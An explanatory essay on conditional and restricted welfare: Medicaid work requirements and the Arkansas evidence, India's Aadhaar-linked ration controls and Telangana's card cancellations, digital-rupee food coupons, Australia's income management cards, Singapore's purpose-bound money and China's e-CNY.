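In November 2025 the Australian Senate passed a law allowing welfare payments to be stopped for people wanted for serious violent or sexual offences. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Antipoverty Centre media hub*, condemned it as punishment before conviction. The government replied that the power applied only to people evading an arrest warrant, and that taxpayers shouldn't support them while they hid from the police. This is coercion of a named person, and it is much narrower than the jobs framework. The objection is that a minister, rather than a court, decides, and can stop the money before the case has been tried.

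The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, places no such demands on conduct, and the dispute there is about discretion. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the scheme planned to have a computer program generate people's budgets from a standard assessment, and that staff would not be able to alter the result. Ministers had said the standard assessment would be fairer and more consistent, and would spare people the cost of collecting medical reports. Consistency helps when people with the same needs get different budgets, but not when the assessment fails to capture someone's needs. Parliament wrote "may" into the jobs framework in 2022 to allow discretion in such cases.

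### Medicaid's 80 hours a month

In July 2025 the US Congress made work a condition of Medicaid for most adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the program's expansion under the Affordable Care Act. They must do 80 hours a month of work, training or community service, study at least half-time, or earn at least US$580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. The law exempts, among others, pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or under, and people who are "medically frail", a category that includes serious mental illness and addiction.

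New applicants must show that they met the condition in at least one month before they applied. People already enrolled must show it at renewal, which for this group will come every six months. States must first try to match data from sources such as payroll records and medical claims. If the state finds no match, it sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove that she complied or was exempt. If she doesn't answer, she loses her coverage and can't get the usual federal subsidy to buy private insurance.

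Whether a state finds a match will depend on how someone earns a living. The wage records that states already hold don't cover a self-employed cleaner, and for employees they usually give one total per employer for each quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,200 in October, $540 in November and nothing in December. Her total is $1,740, an average of exactly $580 a month. A state that accepts the average would pass her, while one that requires proof for December would send her a notice. Robodebt guessed at the same kind of missing detail, although here the guess would favour the claimant.

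The act gave states until 1 January 2027 to start enforcing the work requirement and allowed the federal health secretary to grant extensions to the end of 2028. Nebraska announced in December 2025 that it would be the first to do so, in May 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the requirement would leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

### What happened in Arkansas in 2018

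Arkansas had already tried a similar rule. From June 2018 it required Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to report 80 hours of activity a month, at first only through a website. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost coverage until the following January. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by December. A federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019.

Sommers, Goldman, Blendon and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas*, surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by telephone, some in 2016 and others in late 2018. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49, who were subject to the work requirement, with younger and older Arkansans, whom it did not yet cover, and with people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. A change that appeared only among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 would probably be due to the requirement rather than the economy.

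The share of the targeted group without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, and employment did not rise significantly. More than 95 per cent of the people the rule targeted appeared to be meeting it already or to qualify for an exemption, and a third had not heard of it.

The survey relied on people's own reports of their work and health, and a sample of its size could miss a small rise in employment. Six months is also a short time to find a job. Sommers and colleagues surveyed people again in late 2019 and still found no gain in employment over 18 months, although a court had suspended the rule for part of that time. Most of the lost coverage had returned once the rule ended. Among people who had lost coverage, about half had serious trouble with medical debt, and 64 per cent had put off taking medicine because of the cost.

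### The argument for conditions

Defenders of work conditions argue that because taxpayers support people who are out of work, it is fair to expect those who can work to try. This argument can stand even if the conditions don't raise employment, provided that the penalties fall on people who haven't tried. In Arkansas, fewer than five of every 100 people the rule targeted were neither complying nor exempt, so the rule could have pushed only those few into doing more, while all 100 could lose their coverage over a missing record.

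The second argument is that conditions get people into jobs, and there is good evidence for this in cash welfare. In a 2022 review, the Congressional Budget Office concluded that work requirements in the main American cash program had substantially raised employment among the people they targeted, but it found no such gain from Arkansas's Medicaid rule. One plausible reason is that the cash programs often came with job-search help and childcare, which Arkansas largely did not provide. People who find low-paid work can also replace cash benefits more easily than health coverage, because many of those jobs come without insurance.

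Australia's framework is closer to the cash programs, but DEWR's figures for it mostly measure compliance. In 90 per cent of suspensions, people reconnect before their next payment is due. The threat to their payment plainly gets people to respond to their provider, but it's much less clear that it gets them hired, since the most common way to comply is to attend another appointment.

The new Medicaid rule requires data matching and 30 days' notice, but it still ends cover by default for people whose status a state cannot confirm from its records. Arkansas also used data matching, which excused roughly two-thirds of the people covered from having to report, and the losses came among those it could not excuse this way. Supporters of the new rule can argue that Arkansas ran its scheme badly and that Congress learned from it, and a better website would certainly have saved some people's cover.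 But the 30 days' notice helps only if it reaches people and they can get the papers in time.

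## Food rations in India: fingerprint checks, cancelled cards and digital-rupee coupons

India's food ration system covers about 800 million people, and it can fail them in the same way Arkansas's reporting rule did. A household poor enough to qualify for subsidised grain can still go without it because a fingerprint, name or phone number does not match a record.

The central government buys wheat and rice, and the states deliver the grain to "fair price shops", most of them run by private dealers. Households with a ration card collect their grain there. The National Food Security Act of 2013 entitled most of these households to five kilograms per person a month, and since 2023 the grain has been free. The poorest households have a separate type of card, called Antyodaya.

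Theft was a serious problem in the ration system long before it was computerised. Dealers gave customers less grain than they were owed, or claimed grain for people who did not exist, and sold the surplus on the open market. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated from survey data that about 42 per cent of the grain did not reach households in 2011–12. Later controls were meant to reduce this "leakage".

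### Four ways to lose a ration

1. *Linking.* Officials attach the household's ration card to its members' numbers in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. If nobody in the household has a linked number, the later checks can't work.
2. *Authentication.* At the shop, a member of the household puts a finger on a reader, which compares the print with the one in the Aadhaar database. Worn fingers, a dead battery or a weak mobile signal can all make this fail. States have back-up methods, such as a one-time password sent by phone, but shops don't always offer them.
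3. *Reconciliation.* The state adds up the grain a dealer has recorded giving out and works out how much should be left in the shop. It then subtracts that stock from his next delivery.
4. *Deletion.* Officials cancel cards in bulk because they think the households are fake, duplicated or too well off.

The Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare in 2018, but said that nobody should lose a benefit because authentication had failed. The central government had given states similar instructions in 2017. Neither the ruling nor the instructions could help much at the ration shop, where the dealer decides what to do when a fingerprint check fails.

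### The Jharkhand experiment

In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied these controls in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The state let them randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million ration recipients, began requiring fingerprints. In 2016, 87 of them started authentication, while the other 45 carried on as before for some months. The economists measured leakage by comparing the grain the state sent out with the grain households said they had received.

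Authentication alone did not reduce leakage. The state sent out about as much grain as before, and the average household received about as much. But the value of the ration fell by about 10 per cent among the 23 per cent of households that had no linked Aadhaar number at the start.

Fingerprint checks had no effect on theft, probably because they confirm only that a customer came to the shop. A dealer can still record five kilograms and hand over four. Dealers also had no reason to account for uncollected grain as long as the state kept sending each of them the same amount.

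Reconciliation, which began in July 2017, sharply reduced both leakage and the rations people received. The economists estimate that between a fifth and a third of the cut in grain sent out came from households' rations, and the rest came from leakage.

Households lost rations partly because the state subtracted the stock that dealers had on record from new deliveries. Suppose a dealer receives 1,000 kilograms a month, gives his customers 900 and illegally sells the other 100. After ten months, the records show 1,000 kilograms in a shop that is empty. When reconciliation begins, the state sends him nothing for the next month because he appears to have enough. Unless he buys grain to replace what he stole, his customers don't get their 900 kilograms, even though they all have valid cards and working fingerprints. The state could have written off the old stock and counted only from the first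 day of the new rule. This would have left past thefts unpunished, but customers would have received their grain. Jharkhand suspended reconciliation later that year.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. This figure includes people who were cut off briefly as well as those who were cut off permanently.

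In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and several co-authors objected that the economists' public summaries of an earlier version of the results gave the impression of experimental evidence that leakage had fallen after authentication, when the study "does nothing of the sort". They are right about the experiment, which compared areas with and without fingerprint checks and found no such fall. The state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once, so the evidence on its effect is a before-and-after comparison. That evidence is still fairly persuasive because deliveries dropped as soon as the rule began, but some other change in July 2017 could account for part of the drop.

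### Savings, deleted cards and a disputed death

The government regards the controls as a success. In November 2024 it said that digitisation had removed 58 million fake ration cards. In a release the following year, it put the cumulative savings in food subsidies at ₹1.85 trillion and attributed them mainly to Aadhaar-linked ration cards.

In a sample of ration cards that Jharkhand had deleted between 2016 and 2018, Muralidharan and his co-authors found that nearly 90 per cent belonged to real households. Some of those households may have moved away, held a second card or become too well off to qualify, so this figure is not the share of wrongful deletions. But it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the deleted cards were fake. Deleting a card saves the government the same amount of money whether a dealer invented the card or a real family held it, so an estimate of savings that counts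 every deletion as fraud prevented includes the value of an unknown amount of food that the government owed to people.

In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district. Her mother said the girl had starved after the family's ration card, which was not linked to Aadhaar, was cancelled. Officials accepted that the card had been cancelled but said the girl had died of malaria. Campaigners have since compiled lists of other deaths that they attribute to lost rations, and state governments have usually blamed illness. These cases are hard to resolve because hunger makes people more vulnerable to disease, and poor families rarely have good medical records. The Jharkhand study cannot resolve these cases because it did not measure deaths.

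### Samagra Vedika: how a rickshaw puller acquired a car

In Telangana, in southern India, the data used to judge who was poor was a bigger problem than the fingerprint checks. Since 2016 the state has used Samagra Vedika, a system that links records from many departments to build a profile of each household. The police used it first, to identify criminals. A private company, Posidex Technologies, runs it.

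Samagra Vedika uses "entity resolution", which Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) describes as the use of machine-learning algorithms to merge databases. The software checks whether a name on a ration card and a name in another database, such as the vehicle register, belong to the same person. Without a reliable shared ID number, it compares names, addresses and similar details, and merges the two records if the details match closely enough. An eligibility rule then excludes the household if the merged profile lists an asset such as a car.

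The rule may be reasonable, but it is hard to decide how closely two records must match. Indian names have many English spellings, so a strict test misses real car owners, and a loose one wrongly flags people who have never owned a car. Comparing addresses is of limited help because relatives and members of a community often share both a name and a neighbourhood. In The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified*, SQ Masood, an activist whose petition later reached the Supreme Court, gave the example of the software matching him to someone with the same name in his locality.

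Even a tiny error rate produces many false matches when there are enough comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers' records once in 10 million comparisons and checks every household against two million cars. Each household would be matched to 0.2 wrong cars on average, and about 18 per cent of households would have at least one. Real systems make far fewer comparisons because they first narrow the search to similar names or places, but the records that remain are the ones most easily confused.

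The software mistook Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller and the late husband of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, for Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials reviewing a case had to give reasons and evidence to reject the algorithm's prediction, but needed no evidence to accept it. The family had to prove that it did not own a car, which is much harder than proving ownership with a registration document.

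Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, both without notice. The government at first said they were all fraudulent. The count begins two years before the Samagra Vedika software came into use, so the software can't have caused all the cancellations and rejections.

### What happened when officials checked

Masood's petition challenged the cancellation of 1.9 million cards without a hearing. Telangana's High Court dismissed it on the ground that the pandemic lockdown was over. The Supreme Court of India (2022) called this dismissal a "cryptic order" and in April 2022 told the state to verify all the cancelled cards in the field. According to The News Minute's *‘Should be cautious’, SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*, the judges noted that officials had used 17 parameters to cancel the cards, and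 they demanded an explanation from the state's top civil servant.

About 492,000 households applied for re-verification. By July 2022 officials had examined 205,734 applications and found 7.5 per cent of those households (15,471) eligible, according to data collected by journalists at The Reporters' Collective.

This percentage is a poor guide to how often the state was wrong, because nobody applied on behalf of about three-quarters of the cancelled cards. Some of those cards had presumably never belonged to anyone, but others belonged to families who had moved or who had not heard about the order, which came six years after they lost their rations. A household's income could also have risen or fallen since the cancellation. The figures do establish that thousands of people the government had called fraudsters were entitled to food.

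Bee and at least four other women went to the High Court themselves. According to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, the court found two of the petitioners eligible in November 2023, but they then had to wait for the state to issue new cards. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state invited applications for new ration cards in January 2024 and was using Samagra Vedika to vet them. The first cancellations could have been an honest mistake, but by 2024 the state had reason to doubt the system from a Supreme Court order, its own verification results and a High Court ruling.

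### From grain and cash to digital-rupee coupons

In 2026 the central government began paying food subsidies in digital rupees, the Reserve Bank of India's retail central bank digital currency. The tokens are purpose-bound money, which a household can spend only at approved shops and only on the grain it is entitled to.

Gujarat began a pilot on 15 February, and Puducherry, a small territory on the south-east coast, followed on 26 February. On 14 August the government launched the system for every eligible recipient in Chandigarh and in Dadra and Nagar Haveli, according to Business Standard's *Chandigarh, Dadra & Nagar Haveli to launch CBDC food subsidy transfers* (2026). Later that month, Amar Ujala's *घर-घर पहुंचेगी डिजिटल मुद्रा* (2026) reported a plan to extend it to seven states, including Uttar Pradesh, the most populous in India.

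How much the coupon restricts a household depends on what it replaces. In Gujarat, people collected grain before and still do, so the coupon mostly changes the paperwork. In Puducherry, Chandigarh and Dadra and Nagar Haveli, it replaces money paid into ordinary bank accounts, which households could spend on lentils, medicine or rice from a different shop. They can't do that with the coupon. Officials present this restriction as an advantage. Rediff's *Government To Expand Digital Food Subsidy Programme* (2026) describes the coupon as a "middle path" that makes sure the subsidy is spent on food without the risks of unrestricted cash.

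It is unclear whether unused food coupons expire. The Reserve Bank has said it can program digital rupees with an expiry date. An expiry date would matter most in the territories that used to pay cash, because families there could save the money in the bank for a bad month.

The coupon also changes how people prove their identity. Customers scan a QR code or give the shop a code, and Vikaspedia's *Central Bank Digital Currency in the Public Distribution System*, a government information page, says this removes the need for repeated fingerprint checks. That should help labourers with worn fingerprints. Central Banking's *India launches CBDC pilot using 24/7 grain ATMs* reports that the Gujarat pilot also accepts passwords sent by text message, so a basic phone may be enough for someone without a smartphone. But the coupon creates a new problem for households that have no phone or have changed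 their number. The government has said that the ordinary ration channel will stay open alongside the digital one, so these households' access to food may depend on their shop honouring that promise.

(The Gujarat pilot also uses machines that dispense the grain. If they weigh it accurately, they could prevent the short weighing that fingerprints failed to stop in Jharkhand. The digital rupee is not needed for that.)

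### Phone numbers that have to match

A larger test was due to begin in December in Bhopal and Indore, two districts of Madhya Pradesh with more than 700,000 ration cards between them. Officials have to "whitelist" a household before it can use the new system. According to Nai Dunia (2026), a Hindi newspaper, each listed member's mobile number must be the same in the Aadhaar records and the state's family register. If the numbers differ, the family has to get a record changed and then take everyone's details to the ration shop.

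By 23 November, many households had not completed this process. The figures below come from Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Trails Indore In Ration Card Whitelisting Under CBDC Pilot Scheme* (2026).

| | Bhopal | Indore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ration cards | 348,771 | 368,612 |
| Share of all cards whitelisted | 52% | 63% |
| Share of the poorest households' cards whitelisted | 33% | 46% |
| Cards not yet whitelisted | 166,912 | 137,789 |

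The poorest households were the furthest behind in both districts. Nobody had yet lost food because of this, and some of the cards may have belonged to people who no longer collect rations. But Nai Dunia warned that families not on the list could have technical trouble getting their December grain. If the shops refuse them, about 305,000 cards will stop working because of a condition unrelated to income or need.

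A separate cash scheme in Delhi has already had trouble with digital-rupee wallets. It pays eligible low-income women ₹2,500 a month, and they could choose to receive ₹1,000 of that in a wallet and the rest in a bank deposit. Nearly three months after the launch on 26 August, only 53 women had received money in their wallets, according to *Kiffmeister’s #Fintech Daily Digest (20261129)* (Kiffmeister, 2026), which summarised a report in the Indian Express. Because of the wallet faults, Delhi now puts the whole ₹2,500 into fixed-term deposits for later groups. Under the all-deposit option the money stays locked until July 2029, so a woman who wanted ₹1,000 to spend each month may have to wait almost three years for it.

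When the Puducherry pilot began, the food ministry planned to evaluate it before expanding nationwide in phases, according to Tehelka's *Centre Launches CBDC-Based Food Subsidy Pilot Project*. The scheme has since expanded quickly, and officials have emphasised transparency, faster payment of dealers and less diversion of grain. Policy Circle's *Can digital food currency address PDS design flaws* argues that people will judge a redesigned ration system more by its failure rates than by its novelty. The government does not appear to have published failure rates for the coupons, such as how many entitled households came to a shop and left without grain.

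## Money that limits what can be bought: welfare cards, digital vouchers and the e-CNY

Governments have long paid some benefits in vouchers that work only for certain goods, and India's digital-rupee coupons are a new form of these. Australia went further than most in 2007, when it began restricting how people could spend ordinary welfare income. The restrictions have continued long enough for auditors and economists to study the results.

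### How a card refuses a bottle of wine

Australia's "income management" policy began as part of the Northern Territory National Emergency Response, a federal intervention in Aboriginal communities. The government sets aside 50 to 90 per cent of a person's welfare payment, and she can spend that share only through a special card or approved bill payments. The rest goes into her bank account as usual. Someone on $600 a fortnight with 80 per cent set aside has $480 in restricted funds and $120 she can withdraw in cash.

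There have been three versions of the card, which ANAO, the national audit office, compared in a 2024 audit:

| | BasicsCard | Cashless Debit Card | SmartCard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income management scheme began | 2007 | 2016 | March 2023 |
| Status | Closed to new participants since September 2023 | Ended March 2023 | Current |
| Where it works | Only shops that have registered | Most card terminals, except at blocked merchants | As for the Cashless Debit Card |
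| What it can't buy | Alcohol, tobacco, pornography, gambling, some gift cards, cash | Alcohol, gambling, some gift cards, cash | As for the BasicsCard |

The BasicsCard works only at shops that officials have approved, so an unregistered market stall loses sales to cardholders. The Cashless Debit Card worked at any merchant that had not been blocked. This gave people much more choice, including online shopping, but they could also use the card at a liquor seller that nobody had blocked.

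Blocking whole merchants doesn't work well for a supermarket that sells both bread and wine, so the later cards also use product-level blocking, in which the shop's till holds a list of restricted items. If a customer scans a bottle of wine and presents the card, the payment fails. She can put the bottle back or pay for it another way.

Product-level blocking depends on shops installing the software and coding their stock correctly. By July 2023, the Department of Social Services counted about 8,000 stores with the blocking. But Services Australia, which runs the SmartCard, looked for faults mainly in completed transactions and did not routinely test the blocking in shops. In November 2023 it noticed that a venue in the Northern Territory had not properly coded alcohol and tobacco as restricted. It recorded the same fault at the venue in its December report, without mentioning any action.

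### Who had to use the card, and how they could leave

The Cashless Debit Card trial began in March and April 2016 in two remote areas, Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley in Western Australia. Working-age people on income support in those areas had to take part, whether or not they had had trouble with alcohol or gambling. The government restricted 80 per cent of each participant's payment. The Australian National Audit Office reported in its 2018 audit that about 30 per cent of the local population was Indigenous, but more than three-quarters of participants were. The government later extended the card to other regions, and by September 2022 it had 16,616 users.

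The eligibility rule depended mostly on where people lived and which payment they received, so it was easy to apply correctly. No software assessed whether a particular person drank too much. A woman in Ceduna who never drank still lost control of four-fifths of her income, and the records would show no mistake because she met the criteria.

At first, people could get relief mainly through community panels, which could reduce the restricted share of a person's payment but were slow. From 2019, people could apply to leave the scheme if they could show "reasonable and responsible management" of their affairs, including their finances. Officials also considered factors such as the applicant's criminal record, housing and health, and the interests of their children. A separate exemption covered people if the card put their wellbeing at serious risk.

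People whom nobody had accused of anything therefore had to prove that they could manage money while the government controlled most of it.

### Did the Cashless Debit Card reduce drinking?

The government's main evidence came from the consultancy ORIMA Research, which evaluated the first year. Of 231 participants who said they had drunk alcohol before the trial, 41 per cent (about 95 people) said they now drank less often. In August 2017 the department told its minister that the card had lowered alcohol consumption in both areas.

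The survey could not establish that. The department hired ORIMA only three weeks before the trial started in Ceduna and nine weeks before it started in the East Kimberley, so there was no survey from before the card. Interviewers had to rely on people remembering how much they used to drink and being honest about it in a government survey. ORIMA planned to interview the same people twice, but only 28 per cent of trial participants answered both times.

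ORIMA compared the trial areas with Port Augusta and Derby, which had no card, but trial participants often visited both towns. If someone from Ceduna went to Port Augusta to drink and ended up in hospital there, Ceduna's figures would look better and Port Augusta's worse, and the card would seem to have reduced a harm that had only moved. The crime and gambling statistics for Ceduna were also unhelpful, because 60 per cent of the people they covered lived outside the trial area.

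The auditors rechecked several claims that the department had made to its minister during the trial:

| | Department's advice | Auditors' check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick-ups by the Kununurra community patrol | Fell from April to May 2016 | Alcohol-related pick-ups fell by 36% from April to August 2016, but had fallen by 35% over the same months of 2015 and 62% in 2014 |
| Ambulance call-outs | Fewer in September 2016 than a year earlier | Up 17% from April to October 2016 compared with the year before |
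| School attendance | Anecdotes of an increase | Stable for non-Indigenous pupils, down 1.7% for Indigenous pupils |

These figures don't show that the card did harm, because ambulance call-outs could have risen for many reasons. But the department had presented ordinary seasonal changes as early signs of success.

The first year of the trial cost $18.3 million, including setup costs, or about $8,700 for each of the roughly 2,100 participants. A second audit, in 2022, concluded that the department still hadn't shown that the card was meeting its objectives. The department rejected the auditors' recommendation to conduct another impact evaluation. The SmartCard scheme had no evaluation plan when it replaced the card. Its main performance measure was whether 95 per cent of the people transferred to it had accessed their accounts, which they were likely to do because they needed to buy food.

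### Income management and birthweight

The best evidence on the effects of restricted income comes from the earlier scheme in the Northern Territory, and it is discouraging. The government introduced income management there in stages, so some pregnant women were already under it while others lived in communities it had not yet reached. *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform* (Doyle, Schurer and Silburn, 2020) compares the health of babies born to the two groups. If the order of the rollout was unrelated to existing trends in babies' health, a difference between the groups would be an effect of the policy.

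The policy was meant to protect children by making parents spend at least half their benefits on essentials, but Doyle and colleagues estimated that it reduced average birthweight by 95 grams, about 3 per cent of a typical baby's weight, and raised the share of babies with low birthweight by 3 percentage points. They published an updated version of the study, *Unintended consequences of welfare reform*, in the Journal of Health Economics in 2022.

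It isn't clear why this happened. Announcing early results, the University of Sydney (2017) reported that mothers' smoking and drinking during pregnancy had not changed. The researchers suggested that the cause might be problems with the rollout, for which they found some evidence, or distress at the scheme's compulsory introduction. Until the BasicsCard arrived in September 2008, families depended on clumsier arrangements with particular shops. If those arrangements left pregnant women short of food, a better card might have avoided some of the harm.

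The intervention also brought alcohol bans, more police and other measures to the same communities. If any of these arrived on the same schedule as income management, the estimate could include their effects. A companion study of schools, which the Life Course Centre summarised, found that attendance fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points in the short run. Neither study covers the later Cashless Debit Card, but both are evidence that restricting parents' spending can harm their children.

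### The end of the card and the survival of the restrictions

The Labor government elected in 2022 abolished the Cashless Debit Card. The scheme that replaced it was voluntary for people in Bundaberg, Hervey Bay, the Goldfields, Ceduna and the East Kimberley, but compulsory for those in the Northern Territory, Cape York and Doomadgee.

By 10 March 2023, 4,039 people had moved to the new scheme, 181 of them voluntarily. The auditors give this as 4.5 per cent, the share of transferred users who had volunteered. A more useful figure is the share of people with a choice who signed up, about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 12,800 old-card users who did not have to transfer. Leaving was the default, and some had probably stopped receiving benefits by then, so the figure doesn't prove that everyone else disliked the card. It is still hard to reconcile with claims that users widely valued it.

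A later University of Adelaide review found that former cardholders were generally pleased that the card was gone, while most of the local officials and service providers it consulted were disappointed. The review could not establish how ending the card had affected the problems either group complained about, such as drinking or hardship.

The government's *Income management data summary* (2026) shows 24,731 people in the SmartCard scheme in March 2026 and 8,354 in the older scheme. More than nine in ten of these 33,000 people lived in the Northern Territory, and only about 2,600 were volunteers. Indigenous people made up 79 per cent of the SmartCard scheme, but non-Indigenous people held 408 of its 586 exemptions for parents whose children take part in approved activities, such as school. The data don't show why. Indigenous parents may have found it harder to apply, or may have had less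 chance of meeting the test where they lived.

The compulsory scheme was meant to be temporary. In June 2026 the government removed the end dates from its rules, and a Senate attempt to block the change failed on 7 September, according to The Greens' *Labor extends racist and failed compulsory income management indefinitely* (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the June instrument as no longer in force from 13 October, but the extension probably did not lapse, because Australian law automatically repeals amending instruments once their amendments have taken effect.

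Malarndirri McCarthy, the minister for Indigenous Australians, said that Labor had promised only to abolish the Cashless Debit Card, and that First Nations people had at various times asked to keep the BasicsCard. The Antipoverty Centre's *Labor rewrites history on cashless welfare* quotes Labor's social services spokeswoman, who in April 2022 named both cards and said participation "should be on a voluntary basis". The Australian Parliament's human rights committee has recommended that the government consider paying for legal and social services to help with exemptions and a move to voluntary income management.

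### American limits on sweet drinks and candy

American food stamps can't be used to buy certain goods, such as alcohol and tobacco. For decades, the Agriculture Department refused to let states add to that list. In 2004 it rejected Minnesota's request to exclude candy and soft drinks, and in 2011 it rejected New York City's request to exclude sugary drinks. It changed course in May 2025, when it approved Nebraska's request to exclude soda and energy drinks. By the end of that year, it had approved restrictions in 18 states. The first five, in Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Utah and West Virginia, took effect on 1 January 2026.

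The shop's till enforces the limits, much as it does for the Australian SmartCard, so someone has to decide which products count as candy. Iowa used its sales tax rules, under which a sweet that contains flour is not candy. A shopper there can use food stamps for a chocolate-covered wafer but not for a plain chocolate bar. States restrict different products, so a chain with shops in several states has to program different rules for the same bottle of lemonade.

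Supporters of the limits argue that the program exists to improve nutrition, and that soda doesn't do so. The best test of the idea is a small randomised trial by Harnack and colleagues, published in 2016, which gave food benefits to low-income adults around Minneapolis for 12 weeks. One group could not spend the benefits on sweet drinks, candy and sweet baked goods, a second got a bonus for buying fruit and vegetables, a third had both rules and a fourth had neither. Diets improved most in the group with both rules, and the restriction alone had less effect. Most of the new state limits include only the restriction. Food stamp recipients who have cash can also still use it to buy soda.

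### Singapore's purpose-bound money and a $100 food voucher

An Australian welfare card or American food stamp card restricts an account, whereas purpose-bound money attaches the restriction to particular units of digital money until someone spends them in a permitted way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, set out a standard for purpose-bound money in 2023, after the bank DBS and a government technology team had tested digital vouchers with real shoppers.

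The design has two layers. Inside is ordinary digital money, which can be a tokenised bank deposit, a regulated private token or a central bank digital currency. Outside is a "wrapper", a small program with the spending conditions. Here is how a $100 food voucher might work:

1. A welfare agency locks $100 of ordinary digital money in a wrapper. The conditions are that a woman can spend it only at listed food shops, and only until 30 June. She receives the wrapped money on her phone.
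2. She tries to buy a $20 shirt at a clothes shop. The program looks for the shop on its list, doesn't find it and refuses the payment.
3. She buys $65 of groceries at a listed shop. The program checks the shop and the date, removes the wrapper from $65 and pays the grocer.
4. On 1 July the remaining $35 goes back to the agency.

| After each step | Her voucher | Grocer's plain money | Returned to agency |
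| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency issues the voucher | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Clothes shop refuses it | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| She buys groceries | $35 | $65 | $0 |
| The voucher expires | $0 | $65 | $35 |

The third step distinguishes this from programmable money in the stricter sense. If the conditions stayed attached, the grocer would have $65 that he could spend only on food by 30 June, and he would have good reason not to accept it at face value. Instead, he can use it immediately to pay his staff. The wrapper also already contains the money, so he doesn't have to wait for the agency to reimburse him, as shops often must with paper vouchers.

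The program in this example checks only the shop and the date, so the woman can buy beer if the grocer sells it. To stop her, the program would have to rely on the till for a list of what is in her basket. Singapore's wrapper therefore does not solve the problem Australia had with the venue that coded its stock badly.

The return of the $35 is also the agency's choice, since it could have given the voucher a later expiry date or none. Expiry dates make sense for a stimulus handout meant to get people spending quickly, but much less sense for a poor family's food money.

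### Why this doesn't need a blockchain, and who can change the rule

Singapore's standard uses the kind of program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check together, but an ordinary database can do everything in the example. The agency would keep a row for each voucher, with its owner, balance, permitted shops and expiry date. When a shop requested a payment, the database would check the row, transfer the money and reduce the balance. George and colleagues point out that databases have long been able to store such small programs alongside account balances.

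They argue that it is more important to have a "coherence guarantee", a reason for users to believe that the program will run as written. On a large public blockchain, thousands of independent computers run the same program, and most of them would have to cooperate to change the result. A bank can reverse or alter a payment by itself, and the customer has to rely on regulators and courts.

A blockchain gives a voucher user less protection than this contrast suggests. Someone has to be able to change the list of shops, because shops open, close and get caught cheating, and a blockchain voucher would normally give an administrator that power. Suppose the agency removes the only food shop within walking distance of the woman's home on 10 June, when she has $35 left. The program will refuse her next payment there, exactly as written, and the blockchain will record the refusal. A public record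 would at least let her prove when the list changed, but a database with a published log and a right of appeal could do the same.

In either kind of system, a legislature can protect recipients by limiting how the agency changes the restrictions. For example, the law might let the agency add shops at any time, but require a month's notice before it removes one and forbid it to bring forward the expiry date of money it has already paid out. Without such limits, the agency can start with a broad list of shops and make it much narrower after people have come to depend on the voucher.

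### What China has used the e-CNY for

China's central bank digital currency, the e-CNY or digital yuan, is by far the largest in public use. By the end of November 2025, people and businesses had made about 3.5 billion transactions with it, worth 16.7 trillion yuan. Most were ordinary payments. The documented cases of conditions on its use are narrower than the currency's reputation suggests.

**Expiring handouts.** In October 2020, the Luohu district of Shenzhen held a lottery for 50,000 gifts of 200 yuan each. Winners could spend the money at 3,389 local merchants from 12 to 18 October, but could not transfer it to another person or to a bank account. The authorities took back any unspent money. Other cities have since held similar promotions. Money that people moved into a digital wallet from their own savings had no expiry date. The frequent claim that the digital yuan expires comes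 mainly from these handouts.

Chinese customers often pay for months of gym membership or private lessons in advance and lose their money when the business closes. In 2022, the People's Bank of China's digital currency institute introduced a program that withholds the prepaid money from the merchant until the merchant provides the service. If a parent pays 2,000 yuan for 20 lessons and the school shuts after eight, the school has received 800 yuan and the parent can get 1,200 back. The programmed restriction on the money protects the person who paid.

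**Earmarked public money.** Officials have also used such programs to direct some subsidies to approved purposes. Most public accounts of these projects are government and bank announcements, which describe the projects' purpose much better than their results. There seems to be no published measure of how much misuse the projects prevented or how many legitimate payments they refused.

### Wallets, privacy and the changes of 2026

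The more identification a user provides, the more money she can hold in a digital yuan wallet and spend from it. The most limited kind requires only a mobile phone number. During the pilots, China's central bank capped this wallet's balance at 10,000 yuan and single payments at 2,000 yuan. Higher limits require an identity document and a linked bank account, and a wallet opened in person at a bank may be exempt from any general cap.

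The central bank calls this "managed anonymity". Shopkeepers and the technology companies that run shopping sites don't need to learn who their customers are, which is an improvement on payment apps that collect a shopper's whole history. But Chinese mobile numbers are registered to named people, and the central bank keeps records of transactions. Officials say that phone companies are not normally allowed to give the bank the names behind the limited wallets, and that investigators need a legal basis to get them. Unlike the privacy of banknotes, this privacy depends on the authorities following their own rules.

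Since 1 January 2026, banks in China have paid interest on e-CNY balances in identified wallets, counted those balances among their own liabilities and covered them with deposit insurance. Officials describe this as a move from "digital cash" to "digital deposit money". Before the change, the e-CNY was a direct claim on the central bank and paid no interest, like a banknote. A balance in a bank's wallet is now much closer to an ordinary deposit, although it still runs on the central bank's system. It is doubtful whether such a balance still counts as a central bank digital currency under the usual definition.

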